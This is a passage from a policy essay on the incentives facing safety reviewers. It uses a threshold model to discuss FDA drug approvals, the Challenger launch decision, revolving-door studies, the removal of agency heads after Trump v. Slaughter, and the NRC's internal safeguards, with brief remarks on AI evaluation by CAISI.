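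The reviewer's personal penalties also depend on which errors are discovered. The Nimrod's flaws went unnoticed for decades. If only one false acceptance in ten is discovered during the reviewer's career, a penalty of 99 has an expected value of 9.9, and with d at 1 the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

The model understates the pressure to accept because it assumes that a reviewer who rightly refuses faces no penalty. In practice, applicants complain about sound refusals too, and if a cable car never runs, there is no operating record to show that the refusal was right. If every refusal brings the reviewer a penalty r, the reviewer accepts whenever p is below r/a. When r is larger than a, the reviewer accepts even systems they know to be unsafe.

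### Which error drug reviewers fear

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs based on a chemical never marketed before). From 1963 to 1970, they averaged 16. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients lost far more from missing useful drugs than they gained from the law keeping bad ones away. Critics called the slowdown the "drug lag".

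The timing fits Peltzman's argument. The number of new chemical entities rose slightly before the law, from 39 a year in the early 1950s to 44 a year around 1960, and fell only afterward. But the drop is little evidence of what reviewers feared, because Congress had raised the standard, and a reviewer unconcerned about blame would also have refused more drugs. Some companies presumably gave up on drugs they could not prove effective, which was the purpose of the law.

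Henry Miller, a former FDA official, gives more direct evidence of fear. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, published on a website critical of the agency, quotes his story of a supervisor who agreed that the data on a drug were compelling but would not sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor argued, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller regards this as typical. His example of a mistake that brings public condemnation is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented flu but temporarily paralysed a small number of people.

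Miller's account is one critic's anecdote, but academic work gives a reason to believe it. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) calls approval "reputationally irreversible" for the FDA. Once a dangerous drug is on sale, a quick recall will not repair the agency's reputation, and may harm it further, because the agency is admitting a mistake. Refusals are easier to undo, because the agency only finds that a drug is not approvable yet. Waiting therefore has some value to the agency, especially early in a review, when it knows least about the drug.

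The Vioxx scandal offers a rough test of whether blame over one drug makes reviewers stricter with others. Merck withdrew the painkiller in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A researcher at Tufts University counted 35 "approvable" letters sent between 2001 and 2004, in which the FDA told companies that it might approve a drug if certain conditions were met. Those letters delayed approval by an average of 20 months. The agency sent 36 in less than two years from January 2006, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive. The increase is consistent with blame making reviewers stricter, but the agency may also have learned from Vioxx that its standards were too low, or received weaker applications.

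Organised patients can also put pressure on regulators over delay. During the 1980s, AIDS activists pressed the FDA to approve treatments, and it approved the first, AZT, in 1987. Carpenter and colleagues describe how the pressure then eased, because patients waiting for a better drug pressed the agency less than patients who had no drug at all. Later AIDS drugs were arguably better in many respects, but until at least 1992 the agency took longer to approve them.

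The pattern extends beyond AIDS. After adjusting for many clinical factors, Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease received more media coverage and when its richest patient group had more money. Changes in the party or ideology of presidents and congressional majorities made no apparent difference. Patient groups can also point to a missed deadline when they complain about delay. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that the main penalty for missing a single drug's deadline was criticism from investors, financial analysts and patients' advocates, rather than lost money.

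So the same agency can worry more about wrongly approving one drug and more about delaying another. Pressure from patients might correct excessive caution about a neglected fatal disease, but it is strongest where patients have money and publicity, and delay may do more harm elsewhere. These studies measured how long reviews took, so they do not show that reviewers accepted weaker evidence for the favoured drugs.

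### What the errors cost patients

Judging whether drug reviewers are too cautious requires an estimate of how much risk of error society should accept. Drug trials usually allow a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the conventional limit was too strict for pancreatic cancer by a factor of about ten, and too lax for prostate cancer by a factor of up to two.

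An earlier version under the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the method in detail. They used American data on death and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, and the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07 on the same scale. A false rejection leaves each patient with the disease, and a false acceptance gives each patient the side effects of a useless drug. The calculation also includes harm during the trial, when some volunteers may be taking a useless drug and everyone else is waiting for one that may work.

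| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

These percentages are different from p, the chance that a particular drug is useless given its trial results. But the same values for harm can go into the threshold formula. For pancreatic cancer the threshold is 0.71/(0.07 + 0.71), or 91%, so the regulator should approve a drug unless it is more than 91% sure that the drug does nothing. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%. Both are far higher than the thresholds in the cable car example, because a useless drug does much less harm than a cabin hitting a tower, and an untreated cancer does much more harm than a lost ski season.

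By the 2015 figures, the 2.5% convention was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five, which included breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. But all 25 were among the leading causes of early death. For milder diseases, where side effects matter more than the benefit of treatment, the convention would probably be too lax more often.

The results depend on strong assumptions, including that every drug has an even chance of working before its trial and that all drugs have equally harmful side effects. The results also do not always support giving regulators less evidence. For prostate cancer, the best trial would have about 2,400 patients in each group, while the conventional trials that Montazerhodjat and Lo used for comparison have between 1,150 and about 1,660. A larger trial can reduce both errors, but it means a longer wait.

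If these estimates are roughly right, meeting a general demand for faster or looser drug approval would help people with pancreatic cancer and harm people with prostate cancer. A regulator could do better by publicly setting a different standard for each disease before the results arrive.

### The night before the *Challenger* launch

Robert Lund later realised that, on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof had shifted to Morton Thiokol's engineers, who were trying to show that the shuttle's booster seals would fail. In the model's terms, they could stop the launch only if p was close to 100%.

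The evidence could not meet that standard. On the coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, a lot of soot had escaped past a seal, which suggested that cold was dangerous. But somebody on the call pointed out that soot had also escaped on a launch at 75 degrees. Roger Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had left far more soot, as black as coal. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold seals sprang back into shape, and still had none.

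The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, later told Boisjoly that if the engineers had somehow proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them held. One failure was enough to destroy the shuttle. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, told The Public's Radio in *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers had argued that the risk was much higher, and that proving the launch unsafe was impossible.

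Thiokol also had a lot to lose by refusing. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. The penalty would have applied even if the engineers were right. NASA had already postponed the launch five times. One engineer recalled Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

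Mulloy testified that he had not been applying pressure, and that he always probed a contractor's reasoning to check that it was sound. Such probing is reasonable for a reviewer, and it would normally stop a launch if it exposed gaps in the case for launching. But Mulloy was probing a recommendation to wait, so pointing out gaps in it helped the launch go ahead.

### Vaughan's rival reading

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct, expecting to find what she called "amoral, calculating managers". She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the original documents changed her mind. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she argues that NASA's managers had followed the agency's rules, even in actions that the commission had described as violations.

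Vaughan argues that the decisive errors began years earlier. Boosters repeatedly came back from flights damaged. Each time, engineers and managers treated the damage as a new risk, analysed it, identified a local cause and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The boosters from the next flight were often undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the group had a long record of official findings that the seals were safe enough, and the engineers who objected had to overturn findings they had helped to make.

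Vaughan also explains the meeting differently. The Thiokol engineers set their own deadline, because costly launch preparations would start at midnight, and they sent their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors that undercut the argument, and their criticism was harsher than usual. People at the two NASA sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch. They could not tell that its engineers still objected after their managers changed the recommendation, because Thiokol had muted its telephone line during its internal discussion. Nearly all the Thiokol engineers left expecting more damage to the seals, but not a disaster.

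Vaughan accepts that pressure to keep flying was critical, but argues that it shaped people's judgement before they consciously weighed the risks. In the model's terms, the commission's account is mainly about a high d, while Vaughan's is mainly about a p that had drifted too low. The difference matters for the remedy, because removing the $10 million penalty would have lowered the cost of refusing but would not have made the managers think the seals were more dangerous. Someone outside the group might have convinced them. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers charted temperature against booster damage for every launch and found a clear link, using data that Thiokol and NASA had possessed all along.

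One accident is not enough to show which influence mattered more, and both may have been necessary. The commission has stronger evidence about how the burden of proof changed, because Lund and Boisjoly described the change themselves. Vaughan better explains why experienced people did not notice the change. In NASA's culture, anyone making an engineering argument was expected to provide numbers, and the engineers at the meeting tried to do so. Vaughan thinks this requirement is appropriate for an argument to launch, but that in unprecedented conditions the experts' observations and intuition should be enough to stop a launch.

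### Rivals in the mandates of reviewing bodies

Mulloy was worried about a launch schedule, but a government can make the charge against a reviewer more serious by saying that a refusal helps a rival country. In the model, this raises d. It also makes a sound refusal worse for the reviewer, since the rival may gain whether or not the product was dangerous. Reviewers will find the accusation hard to answer because they seldom know what the rival is doing.

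Official instructions to reviewing bodies now include such language. President Trump opened *Executive Order 14300*, the 2025 nuclear order, by arguing that nuclear energy can "liberate America from dependence on geopolitical rivals". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, presents the reform as a way to make the country a global leader in nuclear energy again and argues that more American energy will help it "compete with hostile foreign powers". Because the order directs the NRC to weigh national security alongside safety, reviewers must now consider competition with other countries as part of their job.

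The same administration gave similar instructions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. The Department of Commerce created CAISI from the former AI Safety Institute and asked it to evaluate "the state of international AI competition" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It also asked the centre to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Carvao (2025) interprets the new name as a shift in priorities from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

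In September 2026, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre's name has changed, but its current mission statement, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still refers to international competition and US dominance, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The NRC can refuse a licence, but CAISI's mission statement gives it no power to refuse a model, and it evaluates American systems under voluntary agreements with their developers. Competition can therefore affect the NRC's verdict directly, while at CAISI it is more likely to affect which tests the staff run and how bluntly they report the results. A CAISI evaluator who finds a serious flaw in an American model may give foreign governments a reason to regulate it, and the centre is supposed to discourage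 unnecessary foreign regulation.

These duties conflict on paper, but that does not show that anyone has softened a finding. The centre also has good reason to study rivals. Its mission includes looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign systems, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One way to test whether the mandate affects its judgement would be to remove developers' names from test results and check whether evaluators rate American and Chinese models by the same standard.

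### When a rival changes the right verdict

A rival's product has no effect on p, but it can sometimes change A or D, and with them the right threshold.

This happens when a refusal would send the same people to something more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 passengers a year will cross a valley on either the applicant's cable car or a rival's. The applicant's would kill one passenger in an average year, and the rival's would kill four. Refusing the applicant would then lead to three more deaths a year. If the rival instead operates in another valley with its own passengers, refusing the applicant saves one life a year, and four of the rival's passengers die either way.

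Delay also does more harm when the product protects people from the rival. A country whose enemy has a new missile may sensibly accept a less thoroughly tested defence, because going without one has become more dangerous. It should still want to know how likely the defence is to fail.

Some dangers could reach everyone, whoever releases the product. Suppose a rival is about to release a system with a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and the applicant's system has an independent 5% chance of causing one. If the applicant's system does nothing to restrain the rival's, accepting it raises the total risk from 10% to 14.5%. Accepting it lowers the total risk only if the applicant's system cuts the rival's risk to below about 5.3%. An applicant who argues that somebody else will build the system anyway would still need to explain how its own release would make the rival's system less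 dangerous.

In many cases the rival threatens only sales or prestige. The legislature that sets the standard should weigh such losses, as it should the lost ski season. They are a poor reason to relax the standard for one application, partly because the rival's reviewers can hear the same argument. If both countries raise their risk threshold from 1% to 10%, neither gains a lead and both have riskier products. Companies can race each other in the same way, as Boeing and Airbus have done.

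The reviewer is also badly placed to judge such claims. Much of the information about a rival may come from the applicant, which benefits from making the rival look close behind, or from secret intelligence that a safety engineer cannot check. It is safer for the reviewer to estimate p from the evidence about the system, and for an official with access to the intelligence to decide whether the rival justifies a higher threshold. That official should have to record the decision and the extra risk accepted.

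## Future jobs and the threat of dismissal

A reviewer's livelihood can also depend on the verdict. The applicant may be a future employer, and a politician who wants an approval may be able to have the reviewer fired. Economists have measured how the hope of a future job affects decisions in several professions. There is much less evidence on the threat of dismissal, but that threat has become more pressing in the United States since June 2026, when the Supreme Court removed the legal protection against dismissal that most heads of independent agencies had relied on.

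### Two predictions about the revolving door

People often move between reviewing bodies and the companies they review, a pattern known as the revolving door. In Japan, for instance, retired officials took jobs at power companies. Some of this movement is useful, because regulators need people who know the industry and companies need people who know the rules. But the hope of a job offer may affect how reviewers decide cases before they leave.

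Suppose the cable car company would pay its reviewer $60,000 a year more than the inspectorate does, for ten years. If the reviewer thinks that refusing to accept the company's safety case would cut the chance of getting that job from 10% to 5%, refusing costs $30,000 on average, even though nobody has offered anything. But a rival company may want the best inspector it can find, to look for flaws in its own safety cases. If a well-argued refusal raised the chance of a similar job there from 10% to 20%, it would be worth $60,000 to the reviewer on average.

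deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call leniency towards a future employer "rent seeking", and call the idea that officials work harder to show off their skill the "human capital" hypothesis. Which effect is stronger should depend on what employers want. A company that wants influence over the reviewer's old colleagues will look for someone friendly, and a company that wants expertise will look for someone good.

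Jobs are also harder to police than bribes. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An industry can reward leniency with jobs without any agreement, because reviewers can see whom it has hired before.

### Favours for future employers

The most detailed evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions made between 2001 and 2016 to the later careers of the examiners who made them. Many examiners leave for the law firms that file patent applications for inventors. After two years at the office, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000. The cover sheet on the office's letters names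 both the examiner and the law firm, so each can identify the other.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to law firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions for the future employer with the same examiner's decisions for other firms, and adjusting for how well each firm did with other examiners. So it doesn't simply reflect lenient examiners or skilful law firms.

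Several other results count against the possibility that examiners simply admired a firm's work, granted its patents on merit and then applied for a job there. Examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but did not. Their grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also lenient towards firms near their old college, which they had chosen before they saw any applications. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

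The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. A rarely cited patent may still be valid, so this is only indirect evidence of false acceptance. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit deals, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

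Credit analysts often leave rating agencies for firms they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used other agencies' ratings to estimate what these analysts' ratings would have been without the prospect of a job. Before switching, analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other firms they covered. The inflated ratings also became less informative when compared with market measures of the firms' credit quality, which is evidence against the possibility that they reflected accurate inside knowledge. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

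### Strictness as an advertisement

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The researchers measured the lawyers' aggressiveness by the damages they obtained, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

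In cases with damages, the SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won more. The toughest were those who went on to firms that often defended clients against the SEC, which had the most use for someone who knew how to build an SEC case. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had won 28% more in damages than those who joined one in the middle of the range. Their cases were 6.8% more likely to have a parallel criminal case and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

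There were also some signs of favours. Lawyers who later joined such firms were weaker on some measures if they were based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if they joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may have mattered more than skill in those jobs.

The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer could have done a company a bigger favour by never bringing charges, and the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but did not charge. Studies of safety reviews can miss favours in the same way. QinetiQ's staff helped the Nimrod safety case get approved by asking no searching questions, and a study of the questions they did ask would have missed this.

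Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) examines Australian nursing home inspectors, whose work is closer to safety review. Inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry identified with it more and had more sympathy for the homes' difficulties in meeting standards. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But neither attitudes nor job hopes explained much of how toughly inspectors enforced the rules in practice. The tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency, perhaps because they were in demand elsewhere or tired of the arguments.

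### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone can be strict in general and still make an exception for one company. The patent and credit studies compare how the same people treated a future employer with how they treated everyone else, while the SEC study mainly compares people who left with people who stayed.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured their accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank. Giving optimistic ratings in general did not improve an analyst's prospects, but giving them to a particular bank's deals improved the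 chance of a job at that bank.

Strictness only helps a reviewer's career if employers can tell that it was justified. Moody's later corrections exposed bad ratings, and the damages in an SEC case are a visible success. A safety reviewer who rightly refuses a reactor has no such record to show. Whether strictness helps also depends on the employer's interests. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer did not pay the damages the lawyer won, and tough enforcement may even bring it clients. A patent firm, by contrast, wants its applications granted, much as a safety applicant wants its case accepted.

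For both reasons, safety reviewers who hope to join an applicant may have more in common with patent examiners than with SEC lawyers. But a mistake would weigh more on a safety reviewer's conscience than on a patent examiner's. Safety reviewers also often work in teams, while patent examiners decide largely alone because busy supervisors approve most of their work with little checking. The size of the patent effect is therefore a poor guide to how lenient a reactor reviewer would be toward a prospective employer.

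### What cooling-off periods cost

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not do certain kinds of work for the industry. Its effect depends on which work it covers. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he could not personally represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that he could still advise them behind the scenes.

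A rule that limits former officials' influence over their old colleagues does little to stop reviewers from being lenient before they leave, since they can still hope for a job with the applicant. To remove that temptation, the rule would have to bar them from working for the applicant at all for some time after leaving.

Such a ban may deter talented people from becoming reviewers, or force the regulator to pay them more. Kempf's results suggest it could also make reviewers less careful. When the likelihood of being hired by a bank rose by one standard deviation, analysts' ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate, apparently because they worked harder. She therefore expects a ban on joining any bank to do more damage than a ban on joining only companies the analyst has recently rated.

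Makkai and Braithwaite reject all restrictions on movement to or from the industry. Their position makes sense for the inspectors they studied, whose hopes of an industry job barely affected enforcement, but Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent results suggest that a narrow ban would sometimes do more good than harm. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend one because they cannot tell from their data whether the prospect of a job also made examiners work harder.

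A narrow ban works best in an industry with many employers. If the cable car's reviewer may not join that company for two years, dozens of others may still want an experienced inspector. But only a handful of companies build advanced AI systems. A specialist might have reviewed most of them, and a narrow ban would then restrict that person almost as much as a broad one. The cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues proposed for AI auditors would have this problem. Paying reviewers during the ban would make it easier to bear, but somebody would have to fund the payments.

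### Protection from dismissal

Cooling-off periods do not help a reviewer who is afraid of losing their current job. Removal protection addressed this threat for the heads of many American agencies. Under this legal rule, the president may dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

The Supreme Court held in 1926, in a case about a postmaster, that presidents could generally remove executive officials at will. Nine years later it made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), William Humphrey, over ideological disagreements, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission did not exercise executive power, because its work was mostly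 like that of a court or a legislature. Congress then created many more agencies, assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

President Trump began dismissing members of such agencies soon after returning to office in 2025. On 13 June, three weeks after the executive order on reforming the NRC, the White House told Christopher Hanson by email that his position as a commissioner was "terminated effective immediately". Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, NOTUS reported, and President Biden made him chair the following year. According to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*, no president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency began work in 1975.

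The email gave no reason. In NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a White House spokeswoman said organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said the president had fired him without cause and contrary to law. The American Nuclear Society (2025), whose members work in the field and want more reactors, warned that arbitrary removals created uncertainty that could delay new reactors.

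Neither the email nor the spokeswoman's statement connected the dismissal to a safety decision. The dismissal can still harm other reviewers, who have to guess what might get them fired.

In September 2025, the three remaining commissioners appeared before a Senate committee. Senator Adam Schiff asked whether they thought they could be fired for finding a reactor design unsafe against the wishes of the Energy Department, the Defense Department or anyone else. Matthew Marzano said there was pressure from the administration, but the commission would not approve a design that fell short of its standards. When pressed on whether he could lose his job over such a decision, he called it a "possibility". Bradley Crowell said he could be fired on any given day "for reasons unknown".

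David Wright, then the chairman, did not say whether he thought he would be dismissed for refusing. "It doesn't matter," he said. "I'm going to make the right decision, and I'll stand by that decision." He added that the commission would ignore Trump's timetable if it lacked the information to judge a design's safety. Wright confirmed that representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, had talked of "rubber-stamp" approvals at a May meeting with senior NRC staff, and testified that he had quickly pushed back.

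In the threshold model, the possibility of dismissal gives a reviewer more to lose from any refusal, even a correct one. Two of the three commissioners acknowledged this possibility, and they had only their own resolve to counter it. They may well have been sincere, but a commissioner who would give in also has good reason to promise otherwise in public. Their testimony is therefore better evidence that the threat existed than that it had no effect.

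### The Supreme Court's ruling

Trump had also fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the public for how officials use it. He reasoned that the public cannot hold a president responsible for officials the president cannot remove. The FTC enforces about 80 laws, writes binding rules and seeks penalties from companies, all of which the majority considered executive work. Slaughter had argued that Congress could set reasonable limits on removal. Roberts replied that this would let Congress take almost any department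 out of the president's control, including the Environmental Protection Agency.

The majority also doubted that removal protection makes officials independent. It argued that officials who are free of the president often end up more subservient to Congress. This argument has some merit, since Congress once made the NRC revoke a policy on very small risks. But a commissioner who has to satisfy both the president and Congress may have more room to refuse either of them than a commissioner whom the president can fire.

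Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the decision "egregiously wrong" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). She argued that the majority had ignored precedent and settled one of the oldest debates in American history on its own authority. She warned that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to base decisions on nonpartisan expertise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She also argued that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them.

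On this last point, the majority saw dismissal as a way to remove officials who frustrate the policies that voters chose, while the dissenters were thinking of its use against officials who apply a law the president would like to ignore. A safety commissioner who rejects an unsafe reactor could fit both descriptions.

### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to let her stay in office while the case continues. It held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before any removal. The ruling is provisional, and Trump may try again with a proper procedure.

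The majority wrote that the appearance of independence was as important to the Federal Reserve's design as independence itself. Former nuclear regulators make much the same argument about the NRC, whose approvals carry less weight abroad if the agency seems to be following orders. But the court based the Federal Reserve's exception on history as well as the usefulness of independence, linking it to the national banks of the country's early decades and to a long tradition of shielding central banking from politics. The NRC, created in the 1970s, has no comparable history.

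### What the ruling means for safety commissions

The case concerned only the FTC, but the dissenters listed other agencies whose leaders a president could now remove, including the NRC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), expects lower courts to settle the remaining doubts agency by agency. Little doubt remains that the ruling covers the NRC, because the agency writes binding rules, penalises companies that break them and grants licences. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, can more plausibly argue that it exercises no executive power. CAISI, whose director also lost the job, is part of an ordinary government department, so the ruling makes little difference to it.

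Future presidents will have the same power. One who opposed nuclear energy could dismiss commissioners for licensing a sound reactor, or leave the commission with too few members to decide anything. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy to swing more between administrations. Such swings are a particular problem for reactors, which can take longer to license and build than a president spends in office.

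Commissioners keep several weaker protections. They serve fixed terms, five years at the NRC and seven at the FTC, so a president who wants to remove one early has to do it openly and get the Senate to confirm a successor. But a fixed term also gives commissioners a reason to please whoever can renew it. Trump nominated Wright for another term at about the time he dismissed Hanson (Morgan Lewis, *Leadership at the NRC*, 2025).

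Party limits have become much less effective. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, but a president does not have to fill the other two seats. After the dismissals of 2025, the FTC had only Republican members, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Majority voting still helps, because a president has to win over several people instead of one. As a made-up example, suppose every member of a commission thinks a reactor is unsafe, and each has an independent 30% chance of giving way to pressure. A single administrator would approve the reactor 30% of the time, a three-member commission about 22% of the time, and a five-member commission about 16%. Vacancies therefore weaken the protection even if nobody fills them with loyalists. A well-publicised firing also weakens it, because it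 frightens all the members at once, so their decisions are no longer independent.

Agencies must still give written reasons for their decisions, and courts can overturn a decision that the record does not support. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess technical findings, so a carefully worded approval may survive. But a record of the reviewers' first recommendation makes a later reversal visible.

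Most of the engineers who examine safety cases are career staff, and civil service rules protect many of them from arbitrary dismissal. The NRC still lost many experienced people in 2025, and the future of these rules is now less certain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the majority had described the president's power over "his subordinates" in extremely broad terms and had made no exception for the civil service. If a later case applied that language to career staff, a president could fire engineers who find safety flaws, as well as commissioners.

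## Nuclear regulators: protections and record

Nuclear reviewers have other protections besides rules about dismissal. Congress separated the US regulator from the agency that promotes nuclear power, and staff who disagree with a decision can put their objections on record. An outside committee checks the staff's work on new reactors, and commissioners usually publish their votes. Japan separated promotion from regulation only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

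### The split of 1974

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and judge whether reactors were safe. In 1972 it held hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor if it loses its water. The hearings revealed that some of its own experts doubted the standards it had adopted, and critics accused it of playing down those doubts because it wanted reactors built. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, while research and development went to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

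Some pressure remained after the split. NRC reviewers still dealt every day with companies that lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. By 2001, one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden" on those companies. That goal is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because a reviewer often has to decide whether a burden is necessary before the evidence is in.

### How staff can object

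Several offices must usually agree to an NRC decision before a senior official signs it. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur and write down why, and managers must then answer in writing. An employee can challenge a position the agency has already adopted by filing a differing professional opinion. A small panel of colleagues examines the objection, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal. Under either procedure, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file.

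Michael Peck used both. He was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a California plant close to several earthquake faults. After surveys found another fault just offshore, Peck argued that it could shake the plant harder than the licence allowed for, and that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the head of the NRC's staff rejected his appeal. The public learned of the dispute from the Associated Press, which had obtained his objection. Peck was still working for the NRC then, as an instructor. No damaging earthquake has hit the plant since, but such earthquakes are so rare that this is only weak evidence about who was right.

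These procedures work only if someone is willing to object. They guarantee an answer, but management still makes the decision. Their main effect is probably on managers. A manager who overrules an engineer in writing leaves a document that investigators would find after an accident, so wrongly accepting a safety claim carries more personal risk for that manager.

### The safeguards committee and published votes

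The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a group of up to 15 outside experts who do not report to the NRC's staff. By law it reviews applications to build and run reactors. The commission can ignore the committee's advice but has to do so in public.

The committee raised a safety problem in 2020, late in the review of NuScale's small reactor. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. In some accidents, the water would boil, leave the boron behind and condense as nearly pure water. If that water flowed back into the core, the reaction might start again. NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix into the returning water, and the committee then supported certification.

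In his May 2025 order on reforming the NRC, President Trump told the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025). Democrats have objected to a bill that would scale the committee down (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

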